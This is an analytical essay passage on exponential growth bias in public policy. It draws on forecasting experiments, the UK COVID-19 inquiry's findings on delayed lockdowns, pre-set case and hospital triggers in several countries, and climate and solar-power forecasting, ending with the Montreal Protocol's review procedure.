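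Logarithmic charts can help people forecast exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic charts were about right and estimates from ordinary charts were too low. When growth was faster, people underestimated it with both kinds of chart, and they did worst with an ordinary chart whose axis ran high enough to fit a more advanced outbreak. A logarithmic scale therefore seems to help people see where a trend is going, even though it makes every doubling look the same size. Hutzler and colleagues had explained the scale to their volunteers beforehand, which a newspaper or a minister's briefing may not do.

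*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports the largest corrections, from a randomised test with 700 online participants in India. Participants saw real case numbers from the United States, without the country's name (338 on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10), and predicted the number on day 35.

| Help given | Average prediction for day 35 |
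|---|---|
| None | 33,325 |
| Predicting in five-day steps | 118,844 |
| Steps, with feedback in numbers | 495,668 |
| Steps, with feedback in graphs | 500,233 |
| Steps, with a forecast range from a model | 480,460 |
| Actual number of cases | 556,676 |

Without help, people underestimated the remaining increase by 94%. Steps reduced this to 77%, and with feedback or a forecast the remaining error was no longer statistically significant. But feedback made the task easier, because participants who received it knew the real figure for day 30 when they predicted day 35, so they were predicting five days ahead instead of 25. An institution with a long lead time has to decide before such feedback arrives.

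The forecast is closer to what a government would have, but the participants were mostly adopting a number from a curve that Banerjee and Majumdar had fitted to the actual data. A real forecaster on day 10 could easily have got it wrong. Continuing the increase of the previous five days in a straight line gives about 21,400 cases on day 35, while continuing the growth factor of those days gives about 2.6 million, nearly five times the actual number, because growth later slowed. Somebody who had completely overcome exponential growth bias, and expected the growth rate to hold, would therefore have badly overestimated the number of cases.

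### Does understanding change what people do?

Banerjee and Majumdar also gave each participant 50 cents to keep or invest in the country's stock market. People who had received help with their predictions invested less and were less optimistic about the economy. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) describes a separate experiment with participants from around the world. People who predicted flatter case curves followed health advice less. Showing earlier cases as plain numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias.

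Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, found a much weaker link between understanding exponential growth and being willing to take precautions. They asked people in four countries how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if each infected person infected two more a day. Only 13% of Americans, 14% of Chileans, 18% of Chinese and 22% of Italians chose three weeks, which the researchers counted as correct. In Chile and Italy, people who chose three weeks were no more willing than others to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children at home or stay away from hospitals. In China, they were less willing than people who answered two months. Fear of the virus was a better predictor in Italy, where people who said it horrified them were 11 percentage points more willing to wear a mask. In Chile, fear made no clear difference either.

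The question is flawed. Read literally, it describes a total that triples every day and reaches a million in about 13 days, which makes "two weeks" the best answer. Three weeks is right only if each person infects others for a single day. Even if both answers count as correct, fewer than a third of people in every country were right, and those who chose two weeks were no more careful either. Willingness to wear a mask was also already above 90% in Chile and China, so better understanding could not have raised it much there.

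In the United States, Podkul and colleagues asked about policy instead of personal behaviour and found that understanding did make a difference. After adjusting for party, worry and other factors, they estimated that 90% of people who answered three weeks would worry more about lifting restrictions too quickly than too slowly. The figure was nearly 20 percentage points lower for people who answered a year. This fits the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, in which correcting the error raised support for distancing. Understanding growth may therefore affect which rules people will accept more than it affects their own precautions. Public acceptance matters more for policy triggers than personal precautions do, but the evidence that understanding affects it comes from a few surveys during one spring, when people were frightened.

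### Experts and officials

Governments can draw on epidemiologists, economists and computer models, so the bias found in the intuition of students and online volunteers might not affect their decisions. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) tested part of this idea in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* In April 2020 they asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians, along with 2,086 members of the public, to predict the pandemic's toll in the UK by the end of the year.

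The experts' median forecast was 4 million infections, the public's was 250,000, and the eventual estimate was 6.4 million. The experts did little better than the public at predicting deaths. They predicted 30,000 and the public predicted 20,000, but about 75,000 people died. The experts were also overconfident. Each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the number of deaths, but only 36% of the ranges did.

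These errors are not all due to exponential growth bias, because the toll in December depended on lockdowns and on a second wave that no simple extrapolation could have predicted. Experts can also overestimate. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% were within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" forecasts were still too high. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three comparisons in which human forecasters tended to predict cases of flu or COVID-19 better than the models they were compared with, but a combination of models predicted COVID-19 deaths better than the humans did.

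Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media and note that the few who advise governments directly are much harder to study. There is even less evidence on officials. Some of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants belonged to a conservation committee of the Pennsylvania legislature, but they answered as individuals. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that all the behavioural studies they review tested individual decisions. None of these studies shows what happens when an official with a poor intuition for exponential growth receives a good forecast and has to act on it with others.

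### From biased people to late laws

Teichman and Zamir nevertheless argue that the bias helps explain why governments responded late to COVID-19 and climate change. Policymakers may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may understand it but answer to voters who don't. Either way, they legislate only once the harm is overwhelming. Teichman and Zamir present this as a hypothesis that fits the cases, and concede that strong causal claims are impossible and that the bias was clearly not the only cause.

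Politics could explain the same delays without any misperception. A lockdown or a carbon tax imposes burdens now, and a politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit for it. Congress took a decade to expand Social Security even though it understood the problem, so a slow response to an exponential problem is weak evidence that anybody misread the curve. The misperception theory is also harder to test if the bias can work through voters, because it then predicts delay whether or not officials are biased.

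A better test is whether officials act once they have a correct forecast, and Teichman and Zamir's own examples are mixed. Britain went into lockdown after modellers at Imperial College London published their projections, but New York's mayor kept schools open against clear expert advice until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign.

The argument is also stronger for COVID-19 than for climate change because the error is larger. At 26% a day, cases multiply about a thousandfold in 30 days, but someone who ignores compounding expects them to multiply less than ninefold. At 2% a year, a quantity grows by 81% in 30 years, and the same person expects 60%. An error that small can hardly explain decades of delay. Teichman and Zamir rely partly on feedback effects that speed up warming, but the bathtub error may be the more important misperception, since it can make waiting look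 safe even to people who know how fast emissions are growing.

Their main remedy is to give experts a larger formal role, as Britain did with its Climate Change Committee, which advises on carbon budgets while elected politicians make the final decision. They also warn that judges may share the bias and strike down an early measure as disproportionate because the threat still looks negligible. A trigger can replace an official's guess with a calculation, but one set at the right level still invites this objection, because voters and judges will see a burdensome measure against something small. If voters and judges misread the curve, the officials who apply the rule will have to explain it to them, and the experiments suggest talking about how much time is left rather than how fast the problem is growing.

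## The COVID-19 record: late decisions and pre-set alert levels

Suppose a new virus kills 1% of the people it infects, each death comes 21 days after infection, and infections double every three days. The first death means that about 100 people had probably caught the virus by three weeks earlier. Infections have since doubled seven times, to roughly 12,800. Even if nobody else caught the virus after the first death, about 127 more people would die.

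Deaths lag infections, so they reflect an earlier stage of the epidemic. The estimate of 12,800 infections is rough, because the first death could easily come from the 20th infection or the 300th. It also depends heavily on the doubling time. If infections double every six days, the first death implies only about 1,100 infections. A government that thinks the doubling time is six days when it is three will therefore underestimate the epidemic by a factor of eleven.

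### What British officials knew

In early 2020 the British government could see only a small part of the country's epidemic and underestimated how fast it was growing. The public inquiry into the response published its findings on government decisions in November 2025. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". The BBC reports that, in the inquiry's view, it should have been clear by the end of January that the virus was a serious and immediate threat. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine.

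Ministers' advisers had told them that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill a great many people. But ministers "did not appreciate the increasing likelihood of this scenario materializing", according to the report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Department of Health also kept assuring them that the country was well prepared.

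In a briefing for the meeting on 2 March, officials expected about eight weeks before the peak, enough time to pass a new law. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes their debate over whether to use the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets ministers make emergency regulations. Officials doubted that a pandemic would pass the Act's urgency test. They called it "a rising tide event", unlike the no-notice crises for which Parliament had designed the Act. They also warned that using the Act might look like an overreaction. COBR agreed that there was "still time to legislate".

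Three weeks later, on 23 March, Johnson announced a lockdown. Parliament passed the new law in three sitting days, and it took effect on 25 March. It contained no specific lockdown power, so ministers used a public health act from 1984. Because that act was available all along, the choice of law probably did not delay the lockdown. But it shows how a legal test of urgency can work against early action on exponential growth, since the threat looks least urgent early on, when it is easiest to prevent.

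Limited testing and weak surveillance hid much of the virus's spread, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which says that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. Containment, the policy of finding and isolating individual cases, had already failed by 12 March. The BBC reports that scientists had not advised abandoning it because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to give it up, and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, concluded that he was wrong to wait.

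Officials also misjudged the growth rate. On 16 March the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recorded a doubling time of five to six days. Four days later SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), a paper by the government's epidemic modellers, estimated that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows fivefold if it doubles every six days and 25-fold if it doubles every three.

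Accounts differ on exactly when the advisers realised this. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told MPs in July 2020 that the advice changed once the modellers saw a doubling time of three days instead of six or seven. The blog julesandjames (2023) published a letter to the Inquiry arguing that documents from March 2020 contradict Vallance's later testimony about those days. If the three-day estimate arrived only after 16 March, the advisers had recommended stronger measures mainly because they had found more cases, and they still thought they had more time than they did.

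On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms and to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. By 20 March the modellers thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, whatever the government did that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. The same lag made it hard to tell whether the lockdown had worked. On 1 April, SPI-M had a survey of people's contacts suggesting that each infected person was now infecting about 0.6 others, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9. But the modellers said hospital cases and deaths could not yet show whether the number was substantially below one.

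### The cost of a week

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had started a week earlier. The figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the Inquiry's use of it.

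The regulator objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction, because the result depended on uncertain assumptions. It had also checked with Ferguson which scenario the model described. The model moved the voluntary measures from 16 to 9 March as well as the lockdown from 23 to 16 March, but the summary implied that only the lockdown moved. The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which rested on all the evidence, not only this model.

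The second correction matters more than the reply suggests. On 9 March the advisers did not know how many cases they were missing. To save the 23,000, the government would have had to act before its advisers found out, so the estimate reflects the harm from weak surveillance as well as slow decisions. A lockdown on 16 March without the earlier voluntary measures would presumably have saved fewer people. The BBC adds that the report does not claim earlier action would have reduced the UK's total of about 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic, because later waves depended on many other things.

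An American estimate is similar. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020), Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman fitted a model to county-level cases, deaths and travel, then simulated the spring with the same changes in behaviour happening earlier. In the version they released that May, changing behaviour a week earlier would have avoided about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total, and two weeks earlier about 54,000. These estimates depend on Americans reacting in the same way when they had seen far fewer deaths, and many might not have.

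Both estimates are lower than simple doubling would suggest. If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier makes the epidemic one-fifth as large and prevents 80% of the deaths. Real epidemics grow less regularly, and growth varied from place to place, so the example at the start of this section is unsuitable for calculating the effect of a week's delay.

Some critics dispute that an earlier lockdown would have been better. UnHerd (2025) published an opinion piece accusing the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, question whether full lockdowns were needed to reverse waves of infection. They also estimate that the British measures cost more than £330,000 per year of life saved, assuming £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output and 300,000 people saved who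 would each have lived another ten years. The health service normally pays up to about £30,000 per year of life gained from a new drug.

The calculation attributes the whole economic loss to the measures, although Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any response. It also concerns how strict the measures should have been more than when they should have started. Simon Wood had earlier used death records to argue that infections were already falling before 23 March. If that is right, the milder measures of 16 March may have been enough, and bringing them forward would have saved lives without a lockdown. Hallett reached the related conclusion that the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the government had introduced those measures earlier.

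### Failing to see and failing to act

The decisions of February and early March mostly reflect poor information, because the testing system missed most cases and the modellers underestimated the growth rate. This differs from the bias in the experiments on case curves, where people had correct numbers and extrapolated them badly. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, goes further, claiming that the scientists advised doing almost nothing. Hallett puts more of the blame on ministers, who could have planned for the worst case without knowing exactly how fast it was coming. None of the UK's four governments had a plan for a lockdown or for how to end one.

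The autumn is a better test of whether officials would act once they could see the virus spreading, because by September 2020 the governments had much better testing and data, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since the spring. Hallett found that England nevertheless chose restrictions that were unlikely to work, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, and rejected a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October. A national lockdown followed on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and introduced them on 23 October. In Northern Ireland, where the governing parties disagreed, the restrictions lapsed for a week, during which cases rose by 25%.

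The existing data were enough to show that cases were rising in those months. Ministers had to choose between certain economic damage immediately and deaths some weeks later, and they put off the decision. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn, so delay was not inevitable. Yet all four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while Alpha, a more transmissible variant, spread, and all four imposed lockdowns again. The UK government, by then led by a different party, listed "a failure to respond quickly enough" among the problems in its 2026 reply to the Inquiry.

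New Zealand acted earlier in its outbreak. On 23 March 2020, with 102 reported cases and no deaths, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a lockdown starting two days later. Relative to population, Britain had reported about as many cases by 15 March. By 23 March it had reported 335 deaths. By the end of the year, New Zealand had 25 deaths and Britain had more than 70,000. The eight-day difference cannot explain the whole gap. New Zealand is remote, it closed its border, and the virus arrived there later, so Ardern had already seen what was happening in Italy.

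Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before it had any cases of its own, and it recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. It had set up a command system for such outbreaks after the 2003 SARS epidemic, which shortened the time it needed to respond. Neither government had to predict the growth of a domestic outbreak correctly, because both treated outbreaks in other countries as sufficient warning and accepted the risk of a false alarm.

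### Hospital triggers

Many governments tried to avoid arguing over each new wave by announcing in advance which numbers would lead to restrictions. The table shows some of these rules and the rough delay between infection and each measurement.

| Rule | Measure | Level for action | Delay after infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College model, March 2020 | New intensive-care cases in Britain per week | 100 to start distancing, 50 to stop | 2–3 weeks |
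| Austin, Texas, strictest stage, December 2020 | New hospital admissions per day, weekly average | About 50 | About 2 weeks |
| Germany, May 2020 | Reported cases per 100,000 people per week | 50 | 1–2 weeks |
| Germany's federal "emergency brake", April 2021 | Reported cases per 100,000 people per week | 100 for three days, 165 for schools | 1–2 weeks |
| US mask advice, July 2021 | Reported cases per 100,000 people per week, or share of positive tests | 50 cases, or 8% positive | 1–2 weeks |
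| US mask advice, February 2022 | Hospital admissions per 100,000 people per week, or share of beds in use | 20 admissions, or 10 where cases exceed 200 | About 2 weeks |

The Imperial rule appeared in *Report 9*, the paper whose projections helped persuade the British government to act. Ferguson and colleagues studied how a country could suppress the virus until a vaccine arrived without staying in lockdown throughout. In their model, distancing began when weekly intensive-care cases passed 100, ended when they fell below 50, and was in force about two-thirds of the time. Starting distancing at a lower number of cases led to fewer deaths.

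Intensive-care cases were the most reliable measure in March 2020, when few people could get a test, but also one of the slowest. On 20 March the modellers reported doubling times of three to five days. At that rate, cases double between three and seven times during a lag of two to three weeks. If there were 100 weekly intensive-care cases when the rule took effect, there would have been between 700 and 12,800 before the restrictions reduced them. Britain had a little over 4,000 intensive-care beds. The rule could therefore work only if infections returned much more slowly after the first lockdown than they had grown before it.

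Instead of adopting the rule, the British government introduced a five-level national alert scale in May 2020. On 21 September the chief medical officers raised the alert from level three to level four, which meant that transmission was high or rising exponentially. That same day, SAGE recommended considering a circuit breaker. Johnson responded with a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs and restaurants, and the lockdown began more than six weeks after the alert level rose. The scale was loosely tied to transmission, but the new level did not require any particular action. England's regional tiers, which followed in October, had fixed restrictions but no numerical threshold that automatically moved an area into a stricter tier, so ministers negotiated with local leaders while cases grew.

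Austin had a more exact system. Modellers at the University of Texas calculated which level of hospital admissions should trigger each stage, aiming to keep intensive care within capacity while minimising time under the strictest rules. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) compared these triggers with other rules in simulations, where France's thresholds, based on intensive-care occupancy, set off the strict measures too late to prevent a catastrophic surge. Admissions rise earlier than occupancy, because occupied beds include patients who arrived weeks ago. Admissions also depend less on testing than case counts do.

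Admissions still lag infections, but the Austin modellers included that lag when they chose the levels. They also updated the levels as they learned more about hospital stays and capacity, so the changes had a technical basis. The difficulty was enforcement. Austin moved to its strictest stage in late December 2020, and the city and Travis County then ordered restaurants to stop serving indoors at 10:30 p.m. over the New Year weekend. The state of Texas sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January. Admissions pushed Austin back into the strictest stage in August 2021. The trigger worked as a warning, but the officials who had agreed to act on it could only give advice, because Governor Greg Abbott had already barred local governments from imposing restrictions.

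### Germany's emergency brake

Germany used reported cases, which rise before hospital admissions do. In May 2020 the federal government and the states agreed that any district with more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week would have to tighten its rules. They chose 50 because they thought local health offices could no longer trace contacts above that level. Districts would reach that limit well before their hospitals filled up. But the number of reported cases also depended on testing, so a district that tested less would look safer.

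The rule applied to districts and did not require a national response. Germany as a whole passed 50 in the second half of October. Federal and state leaders agreed on a partial shutdown on 28 October, and it began on 2 November. By then the national figure was about 120, having more than doubled in a little under two weeks. A district could follow the rule and still be overtaken by a nationwide wave.

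The leaders also raised the threshold for reopening. On 10 February 2021 they said that shops and museums could reopen once the figure was stable below 35, but it fell only to about 57 before rising again. On 3 March they agreed that limited reopening could begin in places below 100, with an emergency brake that would bring restrictions back in any region that stayed above 100 for three days. Leaders who wanted to reopen had nearly tripled the threshold within a month, although wider use of rapid tests gave them some justification.

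As the third wave pushed regions above 100, several states did not apply the brake fully. Some kept shops open to customers with a negative test, and Brandenburg set its own level at 200 for some restrictions. Chancellor Angela Merkel criticised the states on television in late March, but the agreement was politically rather than legally binding, so she had few ways to enforce it.

Parliament then made the brake federal law, and districts generally complied. From 24 April, a district that was above 100 for three days in a row automatically had to limit private meetings and impose a night-time curfew two days later. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165. The government's draft had set the school threshold at 200, so this time lawmakers made a threshold stricter as the numbers approached it.

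Compliance does not prove that the law reversed the wave. National cases peaked at about 169 per 100,000 around 26 April, two days after the restrictions began, so people who had tested positive by then had mostly caught the virus before the law took effect. State restrictions, warmer weather, testing, vaccination and people's own caution probably began the decline, and the law may have sped it up. More clearly, the law removed a decision that state leaders had been avoiding. In November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions, including the use of case numbers. This is some evidence against the fear that judges will strike down a rule because the danger still looks small, though Germany had already been through two deadly waves by April 2021.

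### Changing the measure

Vaccines weakened the link between cases and serious illness, so a threshold based on cases began to overstate the danger. Germany therefore made hospital admissions its main measure in September 2021. In November, federal and state leaders agreed on new levels of three, six and nine admissions per 100,000 people in a week. But hospitals often reported admissions late, and the first published figures were much too low. Germany was therefore relying on a later signal than case counts just as its Delta wave was taking off.

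In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a similar change on 25 February 2022. It had recommended indoor masks for everyone in counties with at least 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people or a high share of positive tests. After the Omicron variant arrived, nearly every county was above that level. Under the new "community levels", the recommendation applied only when hospital admissions or occupied beds were high. A county could now have almost 200 weekly cases per 100,000, nearly two doublings above the old threshold, without the CDC recommending masks for everyone, provided it had fewer than 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 and bed occupancy was not high. Once the change took effect, about 70% of Americans lived in places where the CDC no longer recommended masks for everyone.

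The CDC said it had chosen the measures that best predicted severe illness three weeks later. That is a sensible test for planning hospital staffing but less useful for preventing infections, because many of the patients who will fill the beds have already caught the virus by the time admissions rise. The CDC's mask recommendation had never been binding, and most states that still required masks had announced plans to stop before the agency acted, so its new levels mostly followed decisions that governors had already made.

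Britain handled its exit from lockdown in 2021 differently. Johnson's plan had four steps, each with an earliest possible date and four tests to pass, covering vaccination, hospital admissions and new variants. It left at least five weeks between steps, four to see the effect of the last one in the data and one to give people notice. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) records that the plans were based on data rather than fixed dates, and that all four UK governments took scientific advice and delayed when the Delta variant spread. England's last step moved from 21 June to 19 July.

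The tests did not contain exact numbers, so ministers still had to use judgement, and the vaccines made waiting much easier to defend than it had been in 2020. But restrictions now stayed by default if the evidence was unclear, and the government had already told the public that the dates might slip. In March and September 2020, unclear evidence had meant that people carried on as before while infections doubled.

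## The climate record: slow growth, missed forecasts and automatic adjustments

Governments have had decades to respond to rising carbon dioxide emissions, whereas British Covid infections doubled every few days in March 2020. Total emissions, from fossil fuels and land-use changes such as deforestation, grew by an average of 1.6% a year between 1959 and 2014, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). At that rate they double every 44 years.

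Emissions have since stopped following the exponential curve. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts their growth at 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. The project still expects total emissions to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. Fossil emissions alone will probably fall by 0.4%, largely because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use, though Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise.

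The amount of carbon dioxide in the air has stayed closer to exponential growth. Before industrialisation the air contained about 278 parts per million. The excess above that level was about 38 parts per million in 1959 and will be about 150 in 2026, so it will have doubled twice in 67 years. But level emissions add about the same amount each year, so the excess is now growing more like a straight line. It rises by roughly 2.5 parts per million a year. If it were doubling every 30 years, the rate that fits the record since about 1800, it would be rising by 3.5.

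Warming is even closer to linear, because it is roughly proportional to cumulative human emissions of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, estimates 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, or about 0.2°C a decade at current emissions. Climate change is therefore mainly a test of whether people act in time on a slow trend when the response has a long lead time.

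The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within that budget. In 2021 the IPCC put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, enough for a straight-line decline lasting about 25 years. Scientists have since revised the estimate, but most of the difference comes from what the world has emitted since 2020 began.

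### A trend that everyone could see

Evidence of this trend was available early. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air could cool Europe by 4–5°C, according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Direct measurements began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and *Recent Trends in the Growth Rate of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Tans, Thoning and colleagues) reported that the concentration had risen every year since. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and signed a climate convention in 1992, but annual fossil emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

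Published measurements were not enough to stop emissions growing, but they may have helped. Without them, governments might never have signed the convention or subsidised solar power, and nobody knows how high emissions would have risen.

One possible reason for the weak response is that people stop noticing the change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly this happens by counting how often Americans mentioned the weather on Twitter. They collected 2.18 billion posts with known locations in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, identified those containing weather words, and checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 posts. For each county and week, they related the number of weather posts to the current temperature and to temperatures over the previous 15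 years, both measured against the 1981–1990 average for that week. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded as the unusual weather recurred. In the coldest quarter of the sample, weeks that were 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average no longer attracted extra comment once a county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to two to four years earlier.

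People did not get used to the discomfort of extreme temperatures. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure. The researchers then applied the moving baseline to a high-emissions scenario for the rest of the century. The United States warms a great deal in that scenario, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect by then, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal.

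The baseline comes from cold weeks. The novelty of hot weeks seemed to wear off even faster, but that estimate is less precise and depends on restricting the sample to humid places. The study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues accept that people may keep noticing fires, floods and storms. The study also measures posts about the weather, not support for policies such as a carbon tax.

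Moving baselines probably matter most when growth is slow. A quantity that doubles every 34 years was at 90% of its present level five years ago, so anyone who compares the two levels sees only the last tenth. If the quantity doubles every few months, the same comparison shows nearly all of the growth. Moving baselines may therefore help explain complacency about the climate, but they explain complacency about an epidemic or AI poorly, unless people also reset their expectations much faster when things change quickly.

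### The growth that forecasters missed

While emissions rose, energy forecasters underestimated how fast solar power, one of the remedies, was growing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich governments, publishes projections for each energy source in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The table compares some of its projections for solar generating capacity with the actual figures, in gigawatts (GW).

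| IEA scenario | Quantity | Projected | Actual | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scenario, late 2000s | Total capacity in 2020 | 30 | 773 | 26 |
| Main scenario, 2016 | Total capacity in 2025 | 715 | about 2,800 | 3.9 |
| Main scenario, 2018 | Capacity added in 2025 | about 90 | 605 | 6.7 |
| Main scenario, 2020 | Total capacity in 2025 | 1,319 | about 2,800 | 2.1 |
| Main scenario, 2022 | Total capacity in 2025 | 1,491 | about 2,800 | 1.9 |

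The actual totals for 2025 come from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) and pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The projected totals are interpolated between years that the agency published. Units explain some of the gap, because the projections count power after conversion for the grid and the actual totals count the panels' rated output, but that difference is perhaps a quarter. The 2022 scenario's projection for 2025, only three years ahead, was too low by nearly a factor of two.

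In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern behind these misses. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest sales, then projected that annual installations would stay near that level. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) complained that the agency seemed to find exponential solar growth impossible. In experiments on case curves, people who received feedback at each step corrected most of their error. The IEA also received feedback every year, but it corrected only the starting level and kept projecting little growth in annual installations.

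The IEA rejects the criticism. In its answers to questions about *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it said that none of its scenarios was a forecast. The main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced in detail, and governments later adopted stronger policies. China, for example, greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007.

That explains part of the gap. But solar panels also get 20–25% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles, as Koomey points out, so even flat sales should lower the price and attract more buyers. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades to the roughly 500 GW the world had in 2018 would have made panels 40–50% cheaper. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who favour a fully renewable energy system, reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and wrote in pv magazine that the projections of total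 energy demand had been largely accurate. Demand depends on policy too, so unforeseen policies can hardly be the whole explanation. Solar, which the agency forecast badly, doubled about every two and a half years, while total demand grows slowly.

People plan with projections even when they are called scenarios. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that scenarios from established institutions influence governments and investors whether or not they are accurate, and that higher solar projections could have encouraged more investment.

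Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that Greenpeace, which had no bias against solar power, projected too little of it, as the IEA did. Other projections were too high. To illustrate what the trend implied, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extended solar's 30-year growth rate of 42.5% a year and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use.

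Growth in annual solar additions has now slowed. *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026), which uses a higher count from the trade association SolarPower Europe, reports that additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The association expects them to fall by 8% in 2026, mainly because China has changed its policies, according to pv Europe. The IEA's latest forecast works out at about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). The agency is again predicting that additions will stay near their current level, and this time the market data support it. A forecast that growth will stop eventually comes true if it is repeated every year, but the earlier forecasts were little help to anyone who had to plan a grid in 2016.

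Governments that fixed their support for solar in advance had the same problem. Spain aimed for about 400 megawatts by 2010 and offered a generous guaranteed price. Developers installed more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008 alone, and Spain later cut payments even to existing plants. Germany instead made its guaranteed price fall faster when people installed more panels, so its rule did not need a good forecast. Installations dropped from over 7 gigawatts in 2012 to about 3 gigawatts in 2013, though European duties on Chinese panels may also have contributed.

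### Rules that provide for their own revision

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by about 1998, which was too little to protect the ozone layer. But it also required governments to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. If governments agree to tighten the limit on a substance the treaty already covers, the change binds every member six months after formal notification, without further ratification.

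Governments used this procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Adding a new group of chemicals still takes an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments agreed on one for HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, in October 2016, and the United States ratified it six years later.

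The schedule guaranteed only that governments would meet and have new evidence to consider. They still had to agree each time, and much else made agreement easier. Scientists had announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes. The procedure itself shortened the lead time once governments had decided.

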